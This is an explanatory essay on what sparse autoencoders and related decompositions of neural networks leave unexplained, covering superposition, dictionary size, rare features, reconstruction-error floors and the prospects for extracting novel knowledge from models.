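# What decompositions of neural networks leave unexplained, and how far this limits extracting knowledge from them

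## Reading knowledge out of a network, and what is left unread

A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from training, an automatic process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the network's weights, until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers design that process, but they do not write the mechanisms it produces and almost never understand them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover these mechanisms by examining what a network computes between input and output. Much of the work serves safety, for instance by checking a model for dangerous behaviour before release, but some aims to learn about the world. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an AI system which outperforms every human-designed tool for a scientific task probably represents something that people do not yet know. Someone able to read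 its internals could learn it.

The main tools for reading knowledge out of a network describe its internal state as a short list of recognisable concepts, but they never capture all of that state. The knowledge someone hopes to extract may therefore be in the part the tools miss.

### Microscope AI

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reported Olah's views, including a proposal to build AI systems only so that people can read knowledge out of them. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, replied that the account was accurate and credited the proposal's name, "microscope AI", to Nick Cammarata.

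Developers train a model to predict some body of data, and use interpretability tools to check that it has not become a system that optimises for its own goals. People then use the same tools to learn what the model has learned about the data, and act on that knowledge themselves. The model takes no actions, and its outputs are not the goal. Olah compared this with Google Translate, which gives an ordinary user a translated sentence, whereas a microscope would give access to the linguistic knowledge that makes the translations possible.

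Olah thought agents, systems that act in the world, carried a much wider range of accident risks than microscopes. He also agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and his hopes for interpretability lay mostly elsewhere, above all in auditing models. A second doubt is whether people can learn anything new by looking inside a network. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, gave the example of go. Open-source programs stronger than AlphaGo had been public for a couple of years, and players had changed their openings after watching them, but he knew of no new go knowledge that had come from looking inside the programs.

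Results have improved since. Sharkey and colleagues list several cases. In one, researchers extracted novel chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, and taught them to top grandmasters. Another group analysed an image network and learned of previously unknown cell shapes that predict which proteins immune cells express. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also uses the chess work as its example of knowledge a model found on its own. These are individual findings, and none of them required a full account of the network, which nobody has.

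Olah nonetheless had a full account in mind. He imagined something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network back into code that people can follow, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the model. When the researcher Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of Olah's team proposed as a working definition that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. Goh added that the team was not interested in readable approximations, which is what the tools built since then produce.

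### Activations, directions and superposition

Most of those tools target transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token, a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized language model. Information passes between layers through a running activation called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to.

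In language models, a single number in the list seems rarely to stand for one concept, and a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and each concept as a direction in that space. The activation is then a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Word vectors gave an early hint of this, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In this usage, a feature is a direction that a decomposition treats as one unit of meaning.

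A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. These features interfere with each other, because reading off one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. If each feature is rare, few are present at once and the interference is small. To show the effect, they trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

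Recovering concepts from superposition takes more than a weighted sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a minimal case in which two rare concepts share a single dimension, one raising its value and the other lowering it. A reader that sets negative values to zero can recover each concept almost perfectly as the two become rarer, while every linear reader leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

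Sharkey and colleagues judge that the evidence supports the view that networks represent some concepts as directions, but that some models do not represent every concept this way. A feature also need not be something people recognise. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as human-understandable properties because if AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first.

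### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network trained to undo superposition. It rebuilds an activation from a few features out of a large dictionary. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly simplified, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

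h = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dh + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(h)

Here x is the true activation. The encoder matrix E gives every feature a score, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. The result, h, is a long list that is almost all zeros. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one feature, so Dh adds up the active directions, each scaled by its strength, to give the rebuilt activation x̂. The first term of the loss is the squared length of the difference between x and x̂. The second, S, is a penalty that encourages the use of few features. Designs differ mainly in σ and S. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a learned threshold and adds a fixed penalty for each active feature.

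Subtracting the rebuilt activation from the true one gives the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, and so, for any SAE, good or bad,

activation = reconstruction + reconstruction error.

In an invented example, a network represents four concepts in a three-dimensional space. The activation for one token is x = (3, 1.6, 1.3), which is the sum of 3 units of "French text", 2 of "legal contract" and 0.5 of "deadline", with no "anger". The SAE has all four directions in its dictionary. It scores each direction by its dot product with x and keeps the two with the highest scores.

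| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Legal contract | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| Deadline | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Anger | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.52 | 0 |

The score for "anger" is pure interference, and σ removes it. The decoder then returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). The reconstruction error is (3, 1.6, 1.3) − (3, 1.2, 1.6) = (0, 0.4, −0.3), which is the "deadline" direction at strength 0.5. The squared length of the error is 0.25, a little under 2% of the activation's 13.25, but someone reading the active features would see a French contract with no deadline. If the dictionary had no "deadline" feature, the error would be the same, but nothing in the dictionary would show what it represented. Errors in real SAEs mix several kinds of failure.

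An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation, while a transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features describe a step the network performs.

Transcoders leave an error too, and when researchers swap them into a network to make a replacement model, some steps usually remain undescribed. The main one is attention, which moves information from one token to another in a transformer. The unexplained remainder consists of the reconstruction error, the features missing from the dictionary, and the steps that nobody has modelled.

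### Measuring a decomposition

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of features active on one token. In the example, L0 is 2 and the dictionary size is 4. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs with an L0 of 64 and a dictionary with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Raising L0 normally shrinks the error, but it also lengthens the list of features to read for every token.

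The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time. "Variance explained" is 1 minus the FVU.

The FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so one direction with very high variance can dominate the score. Transformers tend to produce a few enormous values at a few positions, and Delisle and Tan found that between 70% and 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers of the models they tested lay along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds that direction well can get an excellent score even if it rebuilds the rest poorly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, the FVU over everything else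 is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

These dictionaries were fairly small, and the distortion varies widely with the model and with how researchers rescale the activations before training. In Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs, the FVU outside the dominant direction is only about twice the reported FVU. Still, FVUs from different models are hard to compare unless they all exclude the dominant direction.

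Coverage is the share of the concepts a model uses that have a feature in the dictionary. It is the measure that matters for extracting knowledge, and neither L0 nor FVU captures it. Nobody can compute coverage for a language model, because nobody has a list of the concepts it uses. Board games allow a related test, since their rules supply a list of properties that a good player has to track. Shi and colleagues report one such test on a transformer trained on written records of chess games. It measures how well individual features, switched on above some threshold, classify each property of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, and dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.11. Linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on labelled examples of a named property, scored 0.98 on the same activations. The activations therefore contained nearly all the board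 information, but the dictionaries isolated only part of it. The score grades the quality of the match, so 0.48 does not mean that 48% of the properties had a feature and the rest had none. The probes also had an advantage that a tool for discovering unknown concepts cannot have, since their makers knew beforehand what to look for.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers use "dark matter" in two senses for what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah used it for features so rare in the data that no dictionary of practical size will contain them. From the gaps in a dictionary of 13 million features, he guessed that a model has at least a hundred times that many. Engels and colleagues use it for the variance an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever its source, so they study the whole error vector.

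The whole error vector can be computed for any token by subtraction, whereas Olah's rare features are a conjecture about what further dictionaries would find. The two overlap when a rare concept comes up and has no feature, as "deadline" might in the example. But an error vector also contains the parts of common concepts that the dictionary misses, and a rare concept adds almost nothing to the average error because it is absent from nearly every token. A dictionary can therefore have a low FVU and still lack an enormous number of features.

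### Where new knowledge sits, and how much must be read

From here on, "novel knowledge" means something true that a model represents and uses but that people do not yet know. It may be more likely than the rest of what the model has learned to sit in the unexplained remainder, because what people have missed may well be rare in the data, and rare concepts tend to get no feature. But if the knowledge is what makes the model better than people at its task, the model probably uses it often, and an SAE gains by giving it a feature. The dictionary might also contain a feature for it that nobody can make sense of. Olah expected the concepts of systems beyond human level to stay crisp but become alien and increasingly hard to absorb, though useful to anyone who could absorb them. Nobody appears to have tested directly where novel knowledge ends up, so for now we have to infer it from experiments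 on concepts that people already had.

How complete a decomposition must be to be useful depends partly on that answer and partly on the reader's purpose. A scientist who wants one good idea can read selected features until one turns up, but a scientist who wants to claim that nothing more about a disease can be learned from a model needs a nearly complete decomposition. If novel knowledge is spread evenly through what a model represents, a dictionary that covers half of the concepts should hold about half of the discoveries, but if it is concentrated in the concepts the dictionary misses, even one that covers 95% might hold none.

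## Why rare concepts get no feature

A dictionary of limited size fills with common concepts and misses rare ones, because training lowers the average error and rare concepts add little to it.

### What a dictionary slot is worth

A dictionary has a fixed number of slots, each with room for one direction. Suppose a concept is present on a share p of all tokens, always at strength a. Without a feature for it, the squared error on each of those tokens is larger by a². With a feature, that error disappears, but the loss rises by a penalty λ each time the feature is active. Averaged over all tokens, giving the concept a slot lowers the loss by

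value of the slot = p × (a² − λ)

If the concepts' directions are at right angles, their squared errors add up, so the value of giving one concept a slot does not depend on which other concepts have one. The best dictionary of N slots then holds the N concepts with the highest values, which are the N most common if all concepts are equally strong. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive the case in which every concept has strength 1 in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

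Strength can make up for rarity. In the earlier example, "French text" had strength 3 and "deadline" had strength 0.5, so a feature for the first removes 9 units of squared error each time the concept occurs, and a feature for the second removes 0.25. Ignoring the penalty, "deadline" would have to occur 36 times as often for its feature to remove as much error in total. But frequencies can differ by a factor of a million or more, and strengths probably vary much less, so frequency should usually determine which concepts get features.

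The penalty excludes some concepts however often they occur. If a² is smaller than λ, the loss is lower without the feature. In April 2024, Anthropic tested a similar penalty on a four-layer transformer. With the dictionary size fixed at 131,072, a fivefold increase in the penalty cut the average number of active features from 82 to 9 and raised the normalised error from about 0.10 to 0.25.

### Ten million slots for a billion concepts

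Suppose that a model represents a billion concepts of equal strength, that the r-th most common occurs in proportion to 1/r, and that a dictionary has ten million slots. The slots go to the ten million most common concepts, which are 1% of the total. Their share of all occurrences is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000,000) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 16.7 ÷ 21.3 ≈ 78%

If the most common concept is present on every token, about 21 concepts are present on an average token, and the dictionary has features for about 17 of them. Someone reading one token at a time would see most of the concepts present. The 990 million concepts without features each occur less than once in ten million tokens, and together they make up the remaining 22% of occurrences.

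A dictionary ten times as large would have features for 10% of the concepts, which account for 89% of occurrences. This would halve the missing occurrences but still leave 900 million concepts without a feature.

The example rests on several assumptions:

- Frequency falls as 1/r. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, roughly describes words in a text, but nobody knows whether it describes the concepts in a model.
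- All concepts are equally strong.
- Each concept is a single direction at right angles to the others, and takes exactly one slot. Superposition already breaks the first half of this, because its directions overlap.
- Training finds the best possible dictionary, from enough data to include every concept many times.

The 78% depends heavily on the first assumption, as the same sum with other curves shows.

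| Frequency of the r-th concept | Concepts with a feature | Occurrences accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r^0.7 | 1% | 25% |
| 1/r | 1% | 78% |
| 1/r^1.5 | 1% | 99.98% |

With the steepest curve, a dictionary could leave almost no error and still lack 99% of the concepts.

There is little evidence on how concept frequency actually falls with rank, and it is hard to interpret. Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two public SAEs by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th feature, frequency fell as about 1/r^0.74 in one SAE and 1/r^0.57 in the other, where r is the feature's rank. They took these slopes to suggest a curve steeper than 1/r, but by the paper's own formula the slopes are shallower. The slopes may also reflect the SAE dictionaries more than the model, since features need not match concepts one to one.

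### Elements, cities and boroughs

In the best-known test of the link between frequency and features, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million slots.

To check whether a concept had a feature, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each feature responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This search miscounts ambiguous names such as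 "lead".

Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a feature, and elements mentioned rarely or not at all did not. The other categories followed the same pattern, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was roughly the same across categories. For each SAE, this threshold was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

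The 1/r example gives nearly the same threshold. If the most common concept is present on every token, the N-th is present on one token in N, and a dictionary with N live features has none for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues also suggested a connection with Zipf's law, but called it speculative. In their data, the chance that a concept has a feature rises gradually with its frequency, whereas the idealised argument predicts a sharp cut-off. Differences in strength between concepts could explain this, as could noise in the test, which would miss a feature that ranked sixth on the last token.

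Some London boroughs fall below the threshold. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

A dictionary can still hold the information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A reader who already knows the city can combine them, but one looking for something unknown would not know which combinations to try.

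The study also could not separate a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text from its frequency in the model's, because the two texts were very similar. By the slot argument, the first frequency is the one that matters. Researchers can change the SAEs' training text, and some have trained dictionaries specifically for rare concepts.

### From neighbourhoods to coffee shops

Olah's hundredfold estimate of what is missing, in Anthropic's July 2024 update, starts from a similar gap. The 13-million-feature dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, that gives the factor of a hundred, and the missing features are correspondingly rarer. He made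 the same argument about people, since Claude could say who he was but the dictionary was far from having a "Chris Olah" feature. He also suggested there might be features for memorised passages, which could be very numerous and almost never active.

A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion, so the example above is about the size Olah had in mind. But the estimate is rough, because it is based on the number of things the model can answer questions about and relies on the assumption that each has its own feature. If the model represents a coffee shop as a combination of features for the neighbourhood, the type of business and a few details, as in the New York example, it needs far fewer than a hundred new features per neighbourhood.

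Olah also noted that features this rare are less important because they are uncommon. Each one does have less effect on the model's average performance, but it may still be important to someone who wants to learn from the model. A feature for a fact about an uncommon disease might be active on one token in a billion and still be the most useful one in the network.

### Which features the loss function can recover

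So far, the argument has relied on the assumption that a concept with enough value gets its own feature. According to recent theoretical work, this happens only under strict conditions.

The positive results come from idealised data. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats SAEs, transcoders and several related tools as one optimisation problem, and proves that under certain conditions the best solution recovers the true features, meaning the directions that generated the data. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) finds that sparse coding can recover sparse variables one by one if the network's layer is wide enough to carry them, but if the layer is too narrow, the network distorts them nonlinearly and recovery generally fails whatever the size of the dictionary.

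Other work finds that the loss function itself can favour the wrong features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* assumes unlimited data, to separate faults in the objective from faults in training. Even then, merging two concepts into one feature or splitting one concept across several can give the lowest loss. A third failure, absorption, occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a "legal contract" feature might not activate on French contracts because a "French contract" feature does so instead. The paper also shows that finding a concept's direction doesn't guarantee detecting when the concept is present, or vice versa.

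The sparsity term explains much of this. Take two concepts with directions at right angles, both present at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct the activation exactly with a total strength of 2, while a single feature pointing midway between them does so with a strength of 1.41. *C²R* (2026) proves more generally that, for the same reconstruction quality, both TopK and a penalty on total strength favour splitting and absorption over clean separation.

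The merged feature also takes a slot that could have gone to a rare concept. If the two concepts sometimes occur apart, a large dictionary can lower its loss by having a feature for each and another for the combination. Templeton and colleagues saw something like this when the single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Extra slots also went to new subjects, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

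Concepts that vary continuously could use up even more slots. The time of the week, for example, might lie on a curve in activation space, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features that each covered a shorter arc, levelling off only after dozens. They then simulated a dictionary in which the most common concept behaved like this and every other concept was a single direction. With 100 million slots, the dictionary covered only 3 million concepts.

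The same paper gives reasons to doubt that this happens in practice. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if the concept varied in strength, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra slots after about two per dimension. A real dictionary that used most of its slots this way should be full of nearly parallel directions, and the researchers found few in the SAEs they checked for a small Google language model. They leave the question open.

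#### Rare features in synthetic tests

Synthetic data let researchers check which features an SAE has found, because they know the true ones. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the dictionary had 16,384 slots, one for each true feature. The study sorted the true features into five groups by frequency and counted one as found if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction. Training methods that revive inactive features improved recovery even in the rarest group, and the paper's own method did better than those in all five. The training method therefore affects how many rare features an SAE finds, even when there are slots for all of them.

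Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, offer an explanation. They controlled how often each unit of an SAE was active and found that a unit reliably learned a feature when its own activity rate was close to the feature's frequency. If a feature occurs on a share f of inputs and the activation has d dimensions, their theory says that the unit's rate p should satisfy, apart from logarithmic factors,

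f ≲ p ≲ the smaller of √f and d × f

In a model with 2,000 dimensions, a unit can learn a concept present on one token in a billion only if the unit is active on at most about two tokens in a million. A unit active on one token in 10,000 is about fifty times too active. The range of activation rates at which a unit can learn a concept is wide when there are few features relative to dimensions, and it narrows as superposition gets heavier. Chen and colleagues expect heavy superposition in language models.

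They used this finding to build a training method that sets groups of units to different activity rates. The method is sensitive to the choice of rates, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. In one synthetic test with 128 true features, it recovered all of them when the rates covered the right range and 3.9% when they did not. Someone searching a real model for unknown concepts would not know how frequent those concepts are, so they would have to cover a very wide range of rates.

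*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports an even less encouraging result from 200 training runs on synthetic data with up to all of the features in nested pairs. The reconstruction error came close to its lowest possible value, but the SAEs matched at most 3.6% of the true features on average in any setting. They used about ten times as many active features as the data contained. The threshold for a match was a strict 0.95 cosine similarity, and the SAEs were trained with a penalty on total feature strength, which is known to distort feature strengths. Designs such as TopK avoid that distortion, so the result may not carry over to them.

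Such a count isn't possible in real models. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* tests the weaker claim that larger SAEs keep the features smaller ones found and add to them. On two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search, the set of stable features did grow with dictionary size. We would expect this if larger dictionaries got further down a list of real concepts, but it doesn't show how long the list is.

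### What a larger dictionary costs

The obvious way to capture rarer concepts is to add features to the dictionary. By the threshold Templeton and colleagues measured, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion live features.

Such a dictionary also needs more data. If an SAE needs some fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of features. The computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. This suggests that a hundred times as many features would take a hundred times as much data and about ten thousand times as much computation. The estimate extrapolates from a simple rule, and a more efficient method could need less.

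Some dictionary slots also go unused. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The share was 35% in the middle dictionary and 65% in the largest, so a 32-fold increase in slots gave about eleven times as many live features. Some of the dead features could be real but very rare, since a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten million.

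Better training can remove most of this waste. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes changes that left few dead features even in its largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens. Even in that much text, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear only about 40 times.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They estimated that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had, which they called untenable. Olah considered it a critical open question whether some variant of the method could be orders of magnitude more efficient, and thought this possible but very uncertain. Without such a variant, features below some frequency may remain impossible to find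 in practice. Reconstruction error also levels off above zero as dictionaries grow.

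## What the reconstruction error is made of

If the reconstruction error consisted only of features too rare for the dictionary to learn, it would keep shrinking towards zero as dictionaries grew. Since it seems to level off instead, some of it probably has other sources, not all of which could hold knowledge.

### A floor under the error

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives such a curve for TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations. It has two terms. One shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the other, the floor, depends only on k, the number of features active on each token:

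floor = e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085)

The paper's error measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). At k = 64 the floor is about 0.19, and raising k to 512 lowers it only to 0.16. For a dictionary of 16 million features at k = 64, the term that shrinks as the dictionary grows is about 0.07, so the floor makes up almost three quarters of the predicted error.

The floor describes how the error behaves at the sizes people have trained, and is not a mathematical limit. An SAE with unlimited features could, as the same paper points out, reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature by having a separate direction for each possible activation, though that dictionary would be useless to a reader.

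Engels and colleagues found a similar floor in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion weights. They used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and chose SAEs with an L0 of about 60 and between 16 thousand and a million features. If W is the dictionary size, their curve is

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

This gives an error of about 0.31 at 16 thousand features and 0.20 at 10 million, so a dictionary more than 600 times as large removes only about a third of the error. The second figure is an extrapolation to ten times the size of the largest SAE studied.

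Part of this floor could come from undertraining. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that training budgets for Gemma Scope grew more slowly than the dictionaries did, and that the largest SAEs were the furthest from finishing training. The paper fits its own curves to six layers after discarding some measurements, mostly from the two largest sizes, that no curve of this type could fit. A curve with a floor still beat three alternatives, including one with two shrinking terms and no floor, at five of the six layers.

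### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the activation with linear regression in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations, tested it on another 97,000, and scored it by R², the share of the variation in the error that the prediction accounts for.

In one regression, Engels and colleagues predicted the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², as a · x, where x is the activation and a is a vector of learned weights. They report an R² between 70% and 95% across models, layers and SAEs, lowest in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the model's loss on the token, did much worse.

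The earlier French contract example shows why this can work. Suppose the dictionary has only the "French text" feature. The error on that token is then 2 units of "legal contract" plus 0.5 of "deadline", with a squared length of 4.25. If a is 2 times the "legal contract" direction plus 0.5 times the "deadline" direction, a · x is also 4.25. With the same a, a · x also equals the squared length on a token with only one of the two concepts, as long as each concept always has the same strength when present. So an error made of missing features should have a predictable length if the features are nearly at right angles and their strengths are fairly steady.

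The other regression predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix B such that Bx ≈ e. The R² ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as the dictionary size and L0 rose. The predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, which suggests that B did more than correct the length of SAE reconstructions, which tend to be too short (by about 10% in Gemma Scope). A correction for length alone would have pointed in nearly the same direction as x.

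Larger SAEs also do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's squared error across tokens by multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant. The prediction got worse as the gap in size widened, but stayed good overall.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the error into two parts:

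linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

"Linear" and "nonlinear" describe how the error relates to the activation, not the shape of the missing concepts. Since e = x − x̂, and a linear map can reproduce x exactly, the nonlinear error equals the best linear prediction of x̂ from x, minus x̂. This is the part of the SAE's output that no linear map of the activation can reproduce, with its sign reversed.

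At layer 20, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the variance at every dictionary size, while the linear error shrank. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual tokens. Combining the 12.2% figure with their curve splits the error into three parts.

| Dictionary size | Linear error that shrinks with size | Linear error in the floor | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
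| 16 thousand | 0.126 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.20 |

At other layers checked, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, so the constant value of 0.122 may be specific to the middle of the network.

To interpret the split, they proposed a model of the error:

error = unlearned features + dense part + introduced error

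The dense part is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent. The introduced error is the difference between the features the SAE learned and its inaccurate reconstructions of them. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. The match would be exact if everything the SAE missed were at right angles to everything it learned, and none of the introduced error were linearly predictable.

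Engels and colleagues tested the interpretation on artificial activations. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, so they knew every feature and could choose where to add noise. Noise added to the activations had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of the dense part, and noise added to the SAE's output had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of introduced error. But the method failed on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, where removing features without adding noise was enough to produce apparent nonlinear error. They note that random directions are known to be a poor stand-in for real features, but the failure shows that unlearned features can end up in the nonlinear error when superposition is heavy.

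#### Three tests of the split

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether the two parts differ in real models.

- They repeated the length regression on each part, across 329 SAEs. The squared length of the nonlinear error was clearly harder to predict, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features.
- They trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error, choosing an SAE whose two parts were about equal in size. The new SAE left an FVU of about 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. Its features on the linear error were also about five percentage points easier to interpret, as judged by how well a language model could use a written explanation to predict when a feature was active.
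- They added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of the model. Each part recovered roughly as much of the model's lost accuracy as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more than that for the linear error.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ, but only slightly in the second test. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, so even the linear error is far from being just a set of features that the original SAE had too few latents to represent. The third test gives no reason to think the nonlinear error is less important to the model.

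### Features the dictionary has not learned

If the error contains new knowledge, it is most likely in unlearned features, for the reasons about rarity given above. There is good evidence that the error contains such features. The shrinking part of the linear error is hard to explain without them, and *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* finds, on two small language models, that larger SAEs learn some features similar to those of smaller SAEs and others that are entirely new.

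An SAE specialised for one domain can learn some of what a general one misses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the error analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs specialised for clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. The paper attributes this to clinical features that the general SAEs left out and the specialised ones had room for. Someone might want to make discoveries in this field, but nobody has shown that the recovered features included any.

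In the table, unlearned features account for only 0.016 of the variance at 10 million features. As in the Zipf example, hundreds of millions of rare features could fit into a share that small. Some of the error in the other columns may also come from unlearned features, because features in superposition can add to the nonlinear error and a long tail of very rare features can look like a floor.

### Weak and dense signals

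A signal that is spread over dozens of dimensions and present on every token would need dozens of active features to reconstruct. An SAE with an L0 of 60 cannot use that many of its active features on one signal, and a larger dictionary would not help. Engels and colleagues take the 0.064 of linear error in the floor as an estimate of this dense signal. They suggest giving SAEs a small extra channel with no sparsity limit to carry it.

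Concepts too weak to be worth the sparsity penalty could also contribute to the floor. Each one adds little error, but there could be many.

Weak and dense signals could both contain knowledge, since a model can use small differences in its activations. SAE training measures error by the ordinary distance between an activation and its reconstruction. Zaher and colleagues point out that two activations close together by that measure may lead to very different predictions, and two far apart may lead to similar ones. They did not measure how often this happens, and there is no direct evidence that either kind of signal carries anything a scientist would want.

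### Curved concepts

Some concepts lie on curves or surfaces rather than along single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in a value such as an age, a temperature, a day of the week or a colour. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, with similar values close together. Moving an activation along the path from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

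Suppose the time of the week in the earlier example lies on a circle. If the dictionary has eight features spaced evenly around the circle and only one can be active at a time, the average squared error is about 5% of the activation's squared length. With sixteen features it is 1.3%. If two features can be active at once, three features can reconstruct every point exactly. The error from a curved concept therefore depends on how many features the SAE gives it and how many it can use on one token.

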